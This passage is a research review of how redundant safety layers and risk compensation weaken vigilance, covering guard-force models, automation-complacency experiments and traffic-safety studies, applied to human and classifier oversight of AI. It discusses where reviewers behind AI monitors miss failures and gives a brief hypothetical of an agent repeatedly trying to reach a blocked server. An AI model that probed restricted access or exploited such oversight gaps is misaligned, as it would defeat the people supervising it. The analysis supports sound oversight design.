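Bunn replaced Sagan's subtraction with other assumptions. In two of his versions, each new guard leaves the others with 85 or 95 per cent of their previous effectiveness. In another, a lone guard at a large site is only 10 per cent effective, and everybody becomes a fifth more effective with each addition until there are ten. The formula gives these chances of stopping an attack:

| Guards | Each loses 15 points (Sagan) | Each keeps 85% | Each keeps 95% | Each gains a fifth |
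|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |

Even on Sagan's numbers, adding a second guard improves security, and the force becomes worse than a lone guard only when it reaches five. Bunn finds it implausible that effectiveness would collapse to zero, because many sites employ large forces and their managers evidently believe the extra guards help. That is weak evidence, since attacks are so rare that a manager could be wrong for decades without finding out. The effort model gives a better reason for doubt, because guards in it would look harder if they knew how little their colleagues were doing. Effectiveness would fall to zero only if the guards overestimated one another's effort or slackened out of habit whenever the group grew.

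Overcompensation begins when more guards make a site seem secure and managers respond by using its dangerous facilities more heavily or opening new ones. These need guarding too, and the larger force is soon stretched as thinly as the old one was, even though the attackers are no stronger. Norman gives a smaller example of the same rise in exposure, in which people are tempted to run a machine past its first limit because they expect a second limit detector to catch any problem.

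### What the critics disputed

Bunn agrees with Sagan that it is wrong to treat guards as technical parts that have no effect on one another. He adds that a larger force might be worse if managers get more guards on duty by lengthening shifts, which will tire them, or by rushing recruitment, which may weaken background checks. But he concludes only that guard numbers need careful thought. Sagan didn't show that more guards would fail to help, and Bunn points out that Sagan never advised against hiring them.

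Having more colleagues can also make each guard more effective. Guards at some American nuclear plants told interviewers that they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. Bunn argues that they would be more likely to fight if they thought they could win. A larger force can also put two people on every critical task, so that no insider acts alone. And one traitor among 20 guards does less damage than one among five. Similarly, an engineer on night duty who is nervous about stopping an expensive training run might find it easier with a colleague there who agrees with her.

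Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, thinks redundancy has little relevance to the problem. According to Ghaffarzadegan, Apostolakis's reason is that a single guard can't necessarily do the whole job. Suppose stopping a raid takes three guards doing their part, and each guard does so 75 per cent of the time. A force of three then succeeds 42 per cent of the time. A force of five succeeds 68 per cent of the time, even if shirking has cut each guard's reliability to 60 per cent. Two engineers who can each block a code change are redundant in Sagan's sense, but investigators who each understand a different part of a suspicious case are not, and an extra one may be indispensable.

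Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argues that Sagan overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. He divides related failures into those where one failure triggers another and those where an outside cause produces both, and illustrates them with the service record of airliner engines. Common-mode error fits this scheme well, but shirking fits it badly, because a guard may slacken while all her colleagues are doing their jobs properly. Adding a second engine doesn't make the first less reliable, so a good record with engines is little help in predicting what guards will do.

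Carroll (2004) argues in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, according to Ghaffarzadegan, that the most important effect of redundancy is to make people feel safe. Carroll wants organisations to consider how people operate a system as well as the logic of its design. If he is right, guards relax and managers expand because they feel safe, and how impressive the layers look matters more than how many there are.

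### Ghaffarzadegan's simulation

Nobody can run experiments with real terrorists, so Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's argument with a computer simulation. He used system dynamics, which models a system as stocks, flows and feedback loops. A stock is a quantity that builds up or drains away, such as the number of guards, and a flow is a process that changes it, such as hiring. In a feedback loop, a change in one quantity affects others, which in turn affect the first. A balancing loop counteracts the original change, as a thermostat does, and a reinforcing loop amplifies it.

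His main equation separates the size of the guard force from its power:

p(t) = g(t) × e(t)

Here g is the number of guards at time t, e is each guard's effectiveness, and p is the power of the whole force. Security is that power divided by the power needed. Managers hire when security seems too low, but their impression of it lags by about six months, and hiring takes about three more. The simulation starts with eight guards where ten are needed. If every guard stays fully effective, hiring raises security until it settles at the desired level. Ghaffarzadegan then added Sagan's three mechanisms, separately and in combination.

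With common-mode error, security rose at first and then fell before it reached the target. Managers responded by hiring more guards, which made the fall worse. This happened because the model assumes that managers can properly control only ten guards, however large the force grows. When the force goes from 11 guards to 12, the share who are infiltrators jumps from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. Infiltrators also strengthen the attackers, which, after a delay, raises the guard power needed from about 11 to 22. Hiring the twelfth guard therefore cuts security from 99 to 55 per cent. The backfire depends heavily on the jump in the infiltrator share, for which Ghaffarzadegan gives no data. When he let supervision grow in step with hiring, security held up much better, even with shirking and overcompensation still in the model.

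In the simulation, shirking alone leads to wasteful hiring. Guards are fully effective until there are more of them than the site needs. With a surplus of 20 per cent, each works at 70 per cent; with a surplus of 50 per cent, each works at 60 per cent. Effectiveness never falls below 55 per cent. If a site needs ten guards, twelve have the power of only 8.4. Managers notice the shortfall and keep hiring, and at about 17 guards the force is as strong as ten attentive guards. If there is also common-mode error, the extra hiring brings in more infiltrators, and security falls further than it would without shirking.

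Ghaffarzadegan reports that other shirking curves give the same pattern as long as effectiveness levels off above zero. In Sagan's illustration it doesn't, so the simulation doesn't refute him. The result also depends on managers being able to afford to keep hiring. If the money ran out at 12 guards, their force would be weaker than it was with 10.

Overcompensation alone did not make security collapse either. When security seems to be on target, managers in the simulation add risky facilities at about 15 per cent a year, and when it seems 10 per cent better than the target, they expand almost three times as fast. Guards and facilities grow in number together while security stays near the target. Over the first few years, overcompensation reduced the effect of the common-mode error, because managers used their facilities less when security dropped. In longer runs, however, the guard force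 grew too large for managers to supervise, and security fell. Weaker attackers only delayed this fall. In the journal version of *How a System Backfires* (2008), Ghaffarzadegan therefore questions how much the attackers' initial strength matters.

His measure of security leaves out part of the harm. If a country doubles both its nuclear facilities and the guard power protecting them, security in the simulation does not change, even though there are twice as many targets.

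A simulation can show whether a conclusion follows from a set of assumptions, and which of them it depends on. Without field data, it can't show how much guards shirk or how quickly managers expand. The conclusion here depends surprisingly heavily on supervision, which sounds like a detail. A company that hires reviewers in a hurry could take the result as a reason to find out whether senior staff still have time to check the reviewers' decisions, but not as an estimate of what happens if they don't.

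### Defences that nobody misses

Sagan's guards slacken because they know about one another. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a kind of decay that doesn't require this knowledge. In *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, he observes that people can drive through Paris in the rush hour because their mistakes have immediate, visible effects that they can correct. In a plant with several independent defences, a worker who skips one sees nothing happen, because the others still hold.

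The worker may then conclude that the check was unnecessary. Suppose an engineer skips a check 20 times, something dangerous gets past her each time, and the other layers stop 99 in 100 such cases. She still has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no accident, so her reassuring experience is almost no evidence about whether the check is needed.

With this lack of feedback, economic pressure steadily erodes safety. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes work as moving within a space that has three boundaries: economic failure, an unacceptable workload, and the limit of safe performance. Managers push for lower costs, which moves work away from economic failure, and workers look for easier methods, which moves it away from an unacceptable workload. People can see both of those boundaries clearly. Work therefore drifts towards the limit of safe performance, through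 small changes that each seem sensible to the person making them. Norman's "dedicated worker", who props a locked door open with a waste basket to get the job done, is an example.

How close one person is to the safety limit depends on which defences other people have already allowed to lapse. Rasmussen gives the example of a ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. Before the accident, people in different parts of a shipping company had each been trying to save money or time, and none of them could see the whole situation. He thinks blaming such an accident on the final mistake is of little use, because another mistake would probably have triggered it later.

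He also expects that finding hidden faults sooner would help more than making them rarer. If two layers each break once a year at random, and staff repair each within a day, both are down together for about four minutes in an average year. If each fault stays hidden for 100 days, both are down together for about 27 days.

Rasmussen doubts that a wider safety margin will last, because people will probably adapt to it and use it up. Safety campaigns work only while somebody keeps up the pressure. Managers looking for savings will cut a separate safety department first, because its successes are invisible. He would rather show everyone how close they are to the safety limit. That is difficult in software because, as Krasnovsky (2026) notes in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, many useful signals, such as how engineers divide their effort, come as shares of a total. If review falls from 20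 to 15 per cent of working time, the engineers may be neglecting it or simply writing more code. The software also changes so often that a model of its normal behaviour may be out of date before a rare failure occurs.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger and described a drift in standards that she called the normalisation of deviance. A group sees something that its rules do not allow, examines it and decides that the risk is acceptable. When nothing bad follows, the decision becomes a precedent, and the group compares the next, slightly larger departure with that precedent instead of the original rule. At an AI company, a monitoring team might investigate an agent's attempt to reach a blocked server, find a harmless explanation and stop treating single attempts as serious. A few months later it might make the same allowance for repeated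 attempts. Each decision raises the alarm threshold a little, without anyone thinking that the team is breaking a rule.

Better indicators should help much more if the main problem is the one Rasmussen describes, in which workers get no warning. The engineers Vaughan describes could see the warning signs and explained them away.

### Telling the theories apart

A company could test Sagan's explanation against Rasmussen's by having a classifier screen every code change after engineers approve it, and telling only half of the engineers that it exists. If engineers shirk for the reason Sagan gave, only those who know about the classifier should become careless. Rasmussen's theory predicts that both groups will become less careful, because the classifier quietly catches the mistakes of both. That decline should be gradual and speed up near deadlines, while shirking could begin the day the company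 tells engineers about the classifier. Testers could track both groups by inserting known bad cases, called seeded faults.

The company could then show engineers every bad change they had approved, including those the classifier stopped. Rasmussen would expect the engineers to improve. On Vaughan's account, they might instead decide that most of the changes were acceptable. Written records would help detect this, because a team that is normalising deviance is likely to justify each new exception by citing earlier ones, and to refer to the original standard less and less.

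Varying the number of reviewers would test the curves in the table. If the workload is held constant, a team should do best with two reviewers under Sagan's numbers, but should still be improving at four under all of Bunn's versions. Bunn proposed collecting this kind of data from mock attacks on nuclear sites, with both sides using weapons similar to those in laser tag. He warned that guards know when a test is under way, so they will probably shirk less than usual. He also wanted outsiders to design the exercises, because guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirk. With seeded faults, reviewers won't know when they are being tested if they can't tell the faults from ordinary cases.

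None of these tests would detect overcompensation. To detect it, an investigator would need records of what the company released and which permissions it granted before and after adding a layer, and the same records for products that got no new layer. Asking managers beforehand how well they expected the layer to work would also help. If Carroll is right about the feeling of safety, growth in releases and permissions should match the managers' expectations more closely than the layer's measured performance.

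## Laboratory experiments on people who share a check

For decades, psychologists have given people a dull checking task, told some of them that a machine or a colleague is checking too, and counted the errors that get past. A company that told only half of its engineers about a classifier would be using the same design. Most participants are students, and a session seldom lasts more than 90 minutes. But the experimenters know the right answer to every case, which hardly anyone does in a working control room.

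### Watching a machine that usually works

Automation complacency is a danger mainly with machines that seldom fail. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, cite Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) for this point. They cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey for the explanation that operators who keep finding the system right learn to turn their attention elsewhere.

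Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, measured how much people miss as a result. Eighty undergraduates flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that each needed a button press. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and said what to do. The aid stayed silent on six of the 100. The students knew that it could fail and that the gauges were always right. On average, those with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events, and those without it missed 0.18. That is 41 per cent against 3 per cent. (Elsewhere the report gives the aided students 65 per cent accuracy on these events, which would mean about 2.1 misses.)

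Both groups faced the same six events, so the difference can't have arisen because the aid missed the hard ones. The events were easy to detect for anyone who was looking. The failure dependence came entirely from behaviour, because the students assumed nothing had happened when the aid gave no alert.

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. It reduced outright misses by much less. If an unaided student misses about 3 events in 100, only 0.18 in 100 should get past both the aid and an equally vigilant student. At least 2.44 did, so roughly four-fifths of the expected gain disappeared. This estimate is rough, because the six events may not have been typical and Skitka counted any response to them, even a wrong one, as a catch.

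The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed 3.92 of them on average, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one.

Overconfidence in the aid doesn't explain these errors, because the students thought on average that it announced 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent. Those who thought it missed more events tended to make fewer errors, as the effort model predicts. Yet the average student relied on the aid's silence despite believing that it missed nearly one event in five. Students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility tended to miss more events, with a correlation of 0.44. But they answered that question after the task and may have been explaining their own lapses.

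People also find it harder to notice when a machine misses something than when it raises a false alarm. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, had 96 people monitor several automated displays that were right 70, 85 or 95 per cent of the time. Participants overlooked the displays' misses about two and a half times as often as their false alarms, and did worse when they were busier. For a reviewer working behind a classifier, misses are also the more harmful error, because an unquestioned false alarm wastes some time, while an overlooked miss lets the dangerous case through.

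### Two people watching the same machine

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) tested whether a second crew member reduces errors made with an automated aid, comparing 48 students who flew alone with 48 two-person crews. Both members of a crew had to watch for events, but only the pilot pressed the buttons, and the co-pilot also worked through a sheet of multiplication problems. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. Across all conditions, solo students and crews missed an average of 1.85 events and followed an average of 3.25 wrong instructions. Having a second crew member made no significant difference to either number.

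At that rate, two people watching independently would both miss only about one event in ten, or 0.6 of the six. A drop from 1.85 to 0.6 should have shown up clearly in groups of this size, so the crews were probably not two independent checks. The reason is less clear. The co-pilots may have slackened, been too busy with the arithmetic to look, or seen an event and assumed that the pilot had seen it too. Skitka did not measure where anybody was looking.

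Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people, all but one of them students, run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. Participants ordered supplies, exchanged coolant and monitored an automatic controller that made 144 decisions. To check a decision fully, they had to click on two readings before the decision disappeared from the screen. Some participants worked alone. Others believed that the person at the next workstation was monitoring the same controller, and that only their joint result would count.

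Participants working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 decisions, and those with a partner checked 85. The gap widened during the session, as people working alone checked slightly more and people with partners slightly less. In pairs, at least one partner checked 125 decisions, which was not significantly more than one person checked alone.

Cymek and colleagues suggest that loafing can fully cancel the benefit of a second person. Their data don't quite show that, because a small experiment can easily miss a real gain. Two people who each checked as diligently as the solo participants, and chose independently which decisions to check, would have covered 137 decisions between them. The pairs covered 125, about halfway between that and the solo participants' 112, so the best estimate is that loafing cancelled about half of the gain. The controller never made a mistake, so the experiment measured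 how often people checked, not how many failures they caught.

Other experiments with similar simulated plants included failures. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) found that participants who shared the monitoring checked less and were more likely to miss the automation's surprise failures. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) ran two experiments in which people who shared the task found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and a pair's combined score was no better than one person's.

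A quarter fewer detections each is not usually enough to make a second person useless. If a lone monitor finds a share d of the failures, and each partner finds 0.75d independently of the other, the pair finds

1 − (1 − 0.75d)²

By this calculation, a pair finds more failures than a lone monitor unless the lone monitor finds more than 89 per cent. If a lone monitor finds 60 per cent, for example, a pair would find 70. The experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* detected no such advantage, perhaps because people working alone already found about nine failures in ten, because partners tended to miss the same failures, or because the advantage was too small to detect. The loafing disappeared when participants expected feedback on their individual performance, so those who slackened were evidently able to do better.

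### Checking after somebody else

In most AI safety stacks, the checks run in sequence, and a person reviews what a machine has already examined. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested this arrangement in a simulated factory task. Forty-two students spent about 90 minutes searching 320 pictures of circuit boards for 96 defects. One group worked alone, and the other received boards on which a robot arm had supposedly already marked the defects, though the marks were scripted. The robot marked everything correctly for three-quarters of the session and then missed five defects. On average, students working alone found 4.23 of those five (a miss rate of 15 per cent), and students working after the robot found 3.30 (34 per cent).

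The students who followed the robot searched as much as the other group. Both groups uncovered about nine-tenths of each board and were spending about 11 seconds on it by the end. Both said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the robot's partners kept looking without really seeing, as airline pilots did in an earlier study when they glanced at a display and failed to notice that the aircraft was in the wrong mode. If so, a manager who tracks how long each review takes, or whether the reviewer has scrolled to the end, could miss the problem.

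This evidence is weaker than the headline suggests, because there were only five critical defects and the published p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test on the same statistic would give about 0.07. In an earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020), people filled gift bags with cotton balls while working alone, with another person or with a robot. Their output did not differ between conditions, although those working with the robot tended to report less effort.

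Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, replaced the robot with a human partner. Participants searched 320 noisy images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E while ignoring the letter F. Only a tenth contained an E. A coloured frame warned anyone who took too long. Some participants worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team. Cymek then combined the results of first and second inspectors to see what a pair would have found.

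In the first experiment, with 60 participants, the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, and the pairs showed no loafing. People working alone found 40 per cent of the targets, and pairs found 71 per cent, slightly more than the 64 per cent expected if the two inspectors' detections were independent. Pairs also raised more false alarms, 3.0 per pair compared with 1.6 per person working alone, and took twice as much inspection time.

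In the second experiment, with 57 participants, second inspectors saw marks that they believed came from their partner. A script marked every target correctly for three-quarters of the session and then stopped marking any. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, less than the first inspectors' 8.9 seconds but not significantly less than the 7.6 seconds of people working alone. In the final quarter, second inspectors found 34 per cent of the targets, about the same as the 36 per cent found by people working alone. Pairs found 67 per cent, and independence would have given 59. (Cymek compares the pairs with 63 per cent, based on the solo participants' average over the whole session.)

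The averages in these experiments can be used to compare roughly how much protection people's behaviour cancelled. For the circuit boards, the prediction is based on the solo students' miss rate on the five critical defects. The observed figure is based on the assumption that the students who worked with the robot left its correct marks alone.

| Experiment | One person alone misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, as observed | Offset |
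|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, student with an automated aid | 3% | 0.2% | at least 2.4% | about 80% |
| Cymek and colleagues, two people at a chemical plant (decisions left unchecked) | 22% | 5% | 13% | about 50% |
| Cymek and colleagues, student after a robot | 20% | 0.8% | 1.8% | about 5% |
| Cymek, two people, marks hidden | 60% | 36% | 29% | none |
| Cymek, two people, marks visible | 64% | 41% | 33% | none |

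Students in both the cockpit and circuit-board experiments became much less reliable, but the consequences were very different. A student alone in the cockpit missed hardly anything, so her vigilance was valuable and the aid could add little. A student alone with the circuit boards missed a fifth of the defects, while the robot missed a twentieth, so most of the protection came from the robot whatever the student did. Before worrying about a reviewer who relaxes, a planner should find out how good she was on her own, because the most worrying case is an excellent reviewer placed behind a mediocre filter.

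Cymek suggests that workload may explain why loafing was strong in the chemical plant experiment and absent in the letter search, but notes that the experiments also differed in other ways. Cymek and Manzey (2022) had people check the quality of chemicals while doing two other jobs. Those who could see a reliable partner's verdicts checked much less, although the pairs still caught more defects than individuals did. Participants in the letter search had no other task. The chemical plant experiment is closer to the situation of an on-call engineer who also has code to write.

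People who check first seem to be less of a concern. Inspectors who knew that a colleague would check after them found no fewer targets in either letter-search experiment or in an earlier simulation of testing copper parts for cracks. When the colleague could see their marks, they spent more time on each image than people working alone, though the difference fell just short of significance. The chance that a colleague will find their mistakes seems to affect them more than the comfort of having a backup. A company can't assume that the same holds for a team that trains a model and knows about the classifiers downstream, because the classifiers' operators may never trace a failure back to that team.

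### Partners who are not very good

Cymek reports earlier experiments in which people worked harder alongside a low-performing partner, an effect psychologists call social compensation. In a study of document checking, people who came after a highly reliable reviewer spent less time and missed more errors, but people who came after a less reliable one did not. The copper-parts researchers told some second inspectors that their colleague was highly experienced, but that colleague found only 66 per cent of the flaws. These inspectors did no worse than others who had heard nothing about their colleague, apparently because they believed what they saw instead of what the researchers had told them.

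This fits the effort model, in which a weaker earlier layer leaves the reviewer with more to catch. It also fits a meta-analysis of social loafing by Karau and Williams (1993). As Cymek and colleagues summarise it, people loaf more when nobody can judge their individual contribution, when the task seems unimportant, when their partner performs well and when their work duplicates someone else's. Karau and Williams explain loafing much as the effort model does, by proposing that people work on a shared task only as far as they expect their effort to produce a result they value.

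Diffusion of responsibility may also play a part. According to *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations*, Alnuaimi and colleagues gave a brainstorming task to 140 people in 32 teams and found that diffusion of responsibility helped explain why people in larger teams loafed more. However, participants didn't have to stop anything dangerous, and a person who loafed only left the team with a few fewer ideas.

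If reviewers respond mainly to how well they see a filter perform, they may start checking without much attention once it is nearly perfect, as the circuit-board students seem to have done. Telling them that the filter is fallible probably won't help much, since Skitka's students knew that too.

### When the filter leaves almost nothing to find

A good filter also makes dangerous cases rarer for the next reviewer. People miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Cymek gives the example of breast screening, where only 3 to 5 women in 1,000 have cancer. If the effect applies to safety reviewers, a filter that removes nine in ten bad cases could raise a reviewer's miss rate even if the reviewer doesn't know the filter exists.

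Cymek did not vary how common the targets were, so the 60 per cent that people working alone missed can't all be attributed to rarity. Time pressure probably contributed. But her second inspectors were in much the same position as a reviewer behind a filter, because for three-quarters of the session their partner had already marked every target, leaving them nothing to add.

Second inspectors raised their alarm threshold, making 0.42 false alarms each over the session, compared with 1.58 for people working alone and 3.84 for first inspectors. The formula for the best threshold predicts a fall like this. It also predicts more misses, but the data on misses are less clear. Second inspectors found about as many targets as people working alone, but Cymek could compare them only in the final quarter, after the marks had stopped. By then, the other groups were searching less of the area, while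 second inspectors were searching as much as before or slightly more, probably because they had noticed their partner's lapses, which a real reviewer might not see.

Counting false alarms as well as misses helps to distinguish a reviewer who needs stronger evidence before escalating a case from one who is paying less attention. Both miss more harmful cases, but only the first becomes more accurate on harmless ones. A company can tell that reviewer to escalate on weaker evidence, but the instruction won't help someone who isn't taking in what is on the screen.

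### How far the results carry over to AI oversight

People who oversee AI systems often have software to help them stay alert, which may recommend a decision, raise an alert or restrict what they can do. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) ask in *Don't blame me* how such support affects an overseer's moral responsibility. It can also affect vigilance, because it gives the overseer another check to rely on. As with Skitka's student who had the aid, the danger for an overseer with an alerting tool is missing a problem that the tool doesn't flag.

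Some reviewers in an AI stack are language models, which may also behave differently when other safeguards are present. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) simulated groups of ten language-model agents and varied how many were instructed to behave in an aligned way. Increasing that number lowered an index of harmful group behaviour in English but raised it in Japanese. Fukui compares this to risk compensation in traffic. The comparison is loose because the index measures how the agents treated one another, not whether they missed dangerous cases. The Japanese result also depended on which model Fukui used.

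Leniency would be easy to test directly. An experimenter could give a model the same set of code changes with and without a note that an earlier classifier had passed them, and count misses and false alarms in each version. Some leniency would be reasonable, so the set would need to include changes that had fooled the classifier, to measure how many more of them the model approved because of the note.

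For human reviewers, the experiments probably differ most from real work in their length. Linda Onnasch, who worked on the circuit-board study, told Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* that people tend to lose much more motivation in long, routine shifts with little feedback. The chemical-plant participants began to diverge within 48 minutes, which gives her view some support. Participants also know that somebody is watching them, which makes loafing hard to provoke. Both points suggest the experiments understate the problem, but Cymek told Robohub that only tests with skilled workers in real jobs can show how large it is.

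The experiments' low stakes are harder to interpret. A student who misses a crack in an imaginary circuit board loses nothing, while an engineer who approves a security hole in a login page may lose her job, so she will surely look harder. But we need to compare her reviews with and without a classifier, and higher stakes improve both. In the effort model, higher stakes alone don't restore the classifier's lost benefit, but training engineers to follow a fixed procedure could.

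Experience alone may not keep people from relying too much on automation. Skitka reports that pilots in a companion simulation at NASA, who worked in two-person crews, also relied on automation when they shouldn't have. The simulation included no pilots flying alone, so it can't show how much the second pilot helped. Cymek and colleagues cite a 2001 study of aircrews by Mosier and colleagues that found no obvious advantage for teams.

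The partners in these experiments were also unusually isolated. They were strangers behind partitions, and in several cases the partner's work came from a script. Real colleagues talk to each other, so an engineer can ask the person who wrote a suspicious change what it is for, or notice that a teammate has been approving everything on Friday afternoons. But she can also learn that her teammate is excellent and stop reading his work.

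Manzey, Cymek and their colleagues in Berlin ran most of the experiments on shared checking, often using versions of the same simulated plant. Their findings are mixed, which makes it less likely that they simply found what they expected. But any peculiarity of the simulation, such as how quickly decisions disappear from the screen, could have influenced several of the results.

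## Field data from roads, hospitals and software teams

Drivers and nurses have far more to lose from a mistake than students searching pictures of circuit boards, and they do the same work for years. Field data can therefore show whether people still take less care when the stakes are high and the routine is familiar. But researchers can rarely decide who gets a safety measure, so they have to estimate what would have happened without it.

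### Safer cars and riskier driving

To calculate an offset, a researcher has to know how much a measure would help if nobody changed their behaviour. The traffic-safety site Science Serving Society gives the example of a guard rail that engineers expect to make drivers who hit it 10 per cent less likely to die. If deaths fall by only 6 per cent, the offset is two-fifths of the expected benefit.

In the 1960s, American regulators began to require seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety features in cars. Peltzman, who argued that safer cars encourage more intense driving, estimated the effect of these rules on deaths nationwide. According to *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006), he used accident data from 1947 to 1972 and projected the death rate forward from the years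 before the rules, allowing for drinking, young drivers, speed, income and the cost of accidents. The actual death rate was no lower than the projection. Deaths had shifted from drivers to pedestrians, and accidents that damaged property had increased, as he would expect if protected drivers took more risks.

Peltzman's conclusion depends on the accuracy of his projection. Suppose that 50,000 people a year would have died without the rules and that the rules saved 5,000 of them. A model that wrongly projected 45,000 deaths without the rules would show no benefit, even if every driver behaved as before. Crandall and Graham (1984) extended the data to 1981 and added car weight, the share of truck traffic and the types of road used. They found some evidence of extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel the lives saved inside cars. *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on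 HIV prevention that traces the history of risk compensation, describes Peltzman's results as since proven wrong. Even if that is too strong, his results are weak evidence for a complete offset.

The psychologist Gerald Wilde expected riskier behaviour to offset nearly all the benefit of almost any safety measure. In his theory of risk homeostasis, people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they feel they are back at it. His followers often cite Sweden, where deaths and injuries fell sharply after the country switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, then returned to their old level within about a year. But people may simply have taken more care while the roads were unfamiliar, which they could do without having a fixed target.

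Seat-belt laws offer a better test, because different places introduced them at different times. Evans and Graham (1991) compared all 50 American states between 1975 and 1987 and rejected risk homeostasis because the laws cut deaths among car occupants by about 8 per cent, roughly what engineers had predicted. In states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a driver for something else, they also found 3 per cent more deaths among motorcyclists, 9 per cent more among pedestrians and 14 per cent more among cyclists. Compensation is an odd explanation for this, since weak enforcement should put belts on fewer drivers. In Britain, Harvey and Durbin (1986) found 23 per cent fewer casualties among car drivers after the 1983 law, but more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. They cautioned that something else might have caused the increase.

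Vrolix lists many more seat belt studies that support offsetting, but the list is not a fair tally, because that part of her review sets out to summarise research in favour of it. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) used American data on actual belt use. It found that belts saved fewer lives than the government had estimated, but it found no significant support for the idea that belts make drivers careless. A safety measure can fall short of its forecast for other reasons. For example, the most reckless drivers may be the last to buckle up, so a law may first reach the people who need it least. When Newfoundland made belts compulsory, researchers compared its drivers with Nova Scotia's and found no change in speed or following distance that suggested compensation.

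People sometimes drive faster when they put on a seat belt. Streff and Geller had volunteers drive go-karts round a track, and those who started without a belt and then put one on went faster. In the Netherlands, Janssen (1994) persuaded drivers who never wore belts to wear them on a motorway, and they went faster too. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, by one of the go-kart researchers, adds that the Dutch drivers also followed more closely and braked later. Both experiments tested people who had just gained an unfamiliar protection, which is when they would notice it most, so they don't show what people do after wearing a belt for ten years.

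### Brakes, racing cars and helmets

Anti-lock brakes stop a car's wheels from locking, so the driver can still steer while braking hard. Aschenbrenner and Biehl followed a Munich taxi fleet for several years, comparing cars that had these brakes with otherwise identical cars that did not. Vrolix reports that the taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference could easily be chance. Their drivers went faster, cornered more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and more often got into situations where someone had to act quickly to avoid a crash.

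This is the best evidence for a complete offset on the road, because the researchers observed the driving as well as counting the accidents. But it shows a complete offset only if the brakes would have prevented a good number of accidents had drivers not changed how they drove, and nobody knows how many they would have prevented in city traffic.

On the airport road in Oslo, taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front more closely than those without, leaving a gap of 2.2 seconds instead of 2.8. At 80 kilometres an hour, those gaps are 49 and 62 metres.

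Accident statistics alone can also mislead in the other direction, by suggesting risk compensation where there was none. Evans and Gerrish (1996) found that on wet American roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32 per cent less likely to run into the car in front but 30 per cent more likely to be hit from behind. The two effects nearly cancelled out. The most likely explanation is that these cars stopped faster than the cars behind them could, which doesn't require any driver to have become careless. Similarly, if an AI company adds a classifier and successful attacks don't fall, its reviewers may have become less careful, or the attackers may have moved to a route that the classifier doesn't cover.

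Racing drivers have an unusually strong motive to drive faster when their cars become safer. *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) used records of individual drivers and races from NASCAR, the American stock-car series. It found that drivers raced more recklessly as their cars became safer, but not enough to cancel the safety gain. The go-kart researcher describes the same pattern in American football, where players in full padding take more risks than they would without it but still suffer far fewer injuries.

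Driver-assistance systems are closer to AI monitoring because they warn drivers instead of protecting their bodies. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) matched all 2.6 million private cars in Israel with a year's speeding tickets. Car models with a lane, distance or pedestrian warning had roughly 11 to 14 per cent more speeding tickets than comparable models without one. After the study accounted for parking tickets, as a measure of how readily a model's drivers break rules, the link remained only among the rule-breakers. The study compared car models rather than the same drivers before and after they had the warnings, so the link may exist because fast drivers buy well-equipped cars. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on averages, because a new AI safety layer might leave most reviewers unaffected and make a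 few much worse.

The problem with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, is that drivers pay less attention. In a simulator study that Vrolix describes, drivers using the system reacted later to a stationary queue of traffic and hit it more often than drivers without the system. Those using it knew about its limits, just as Skitka's students knew that their aid could fail.

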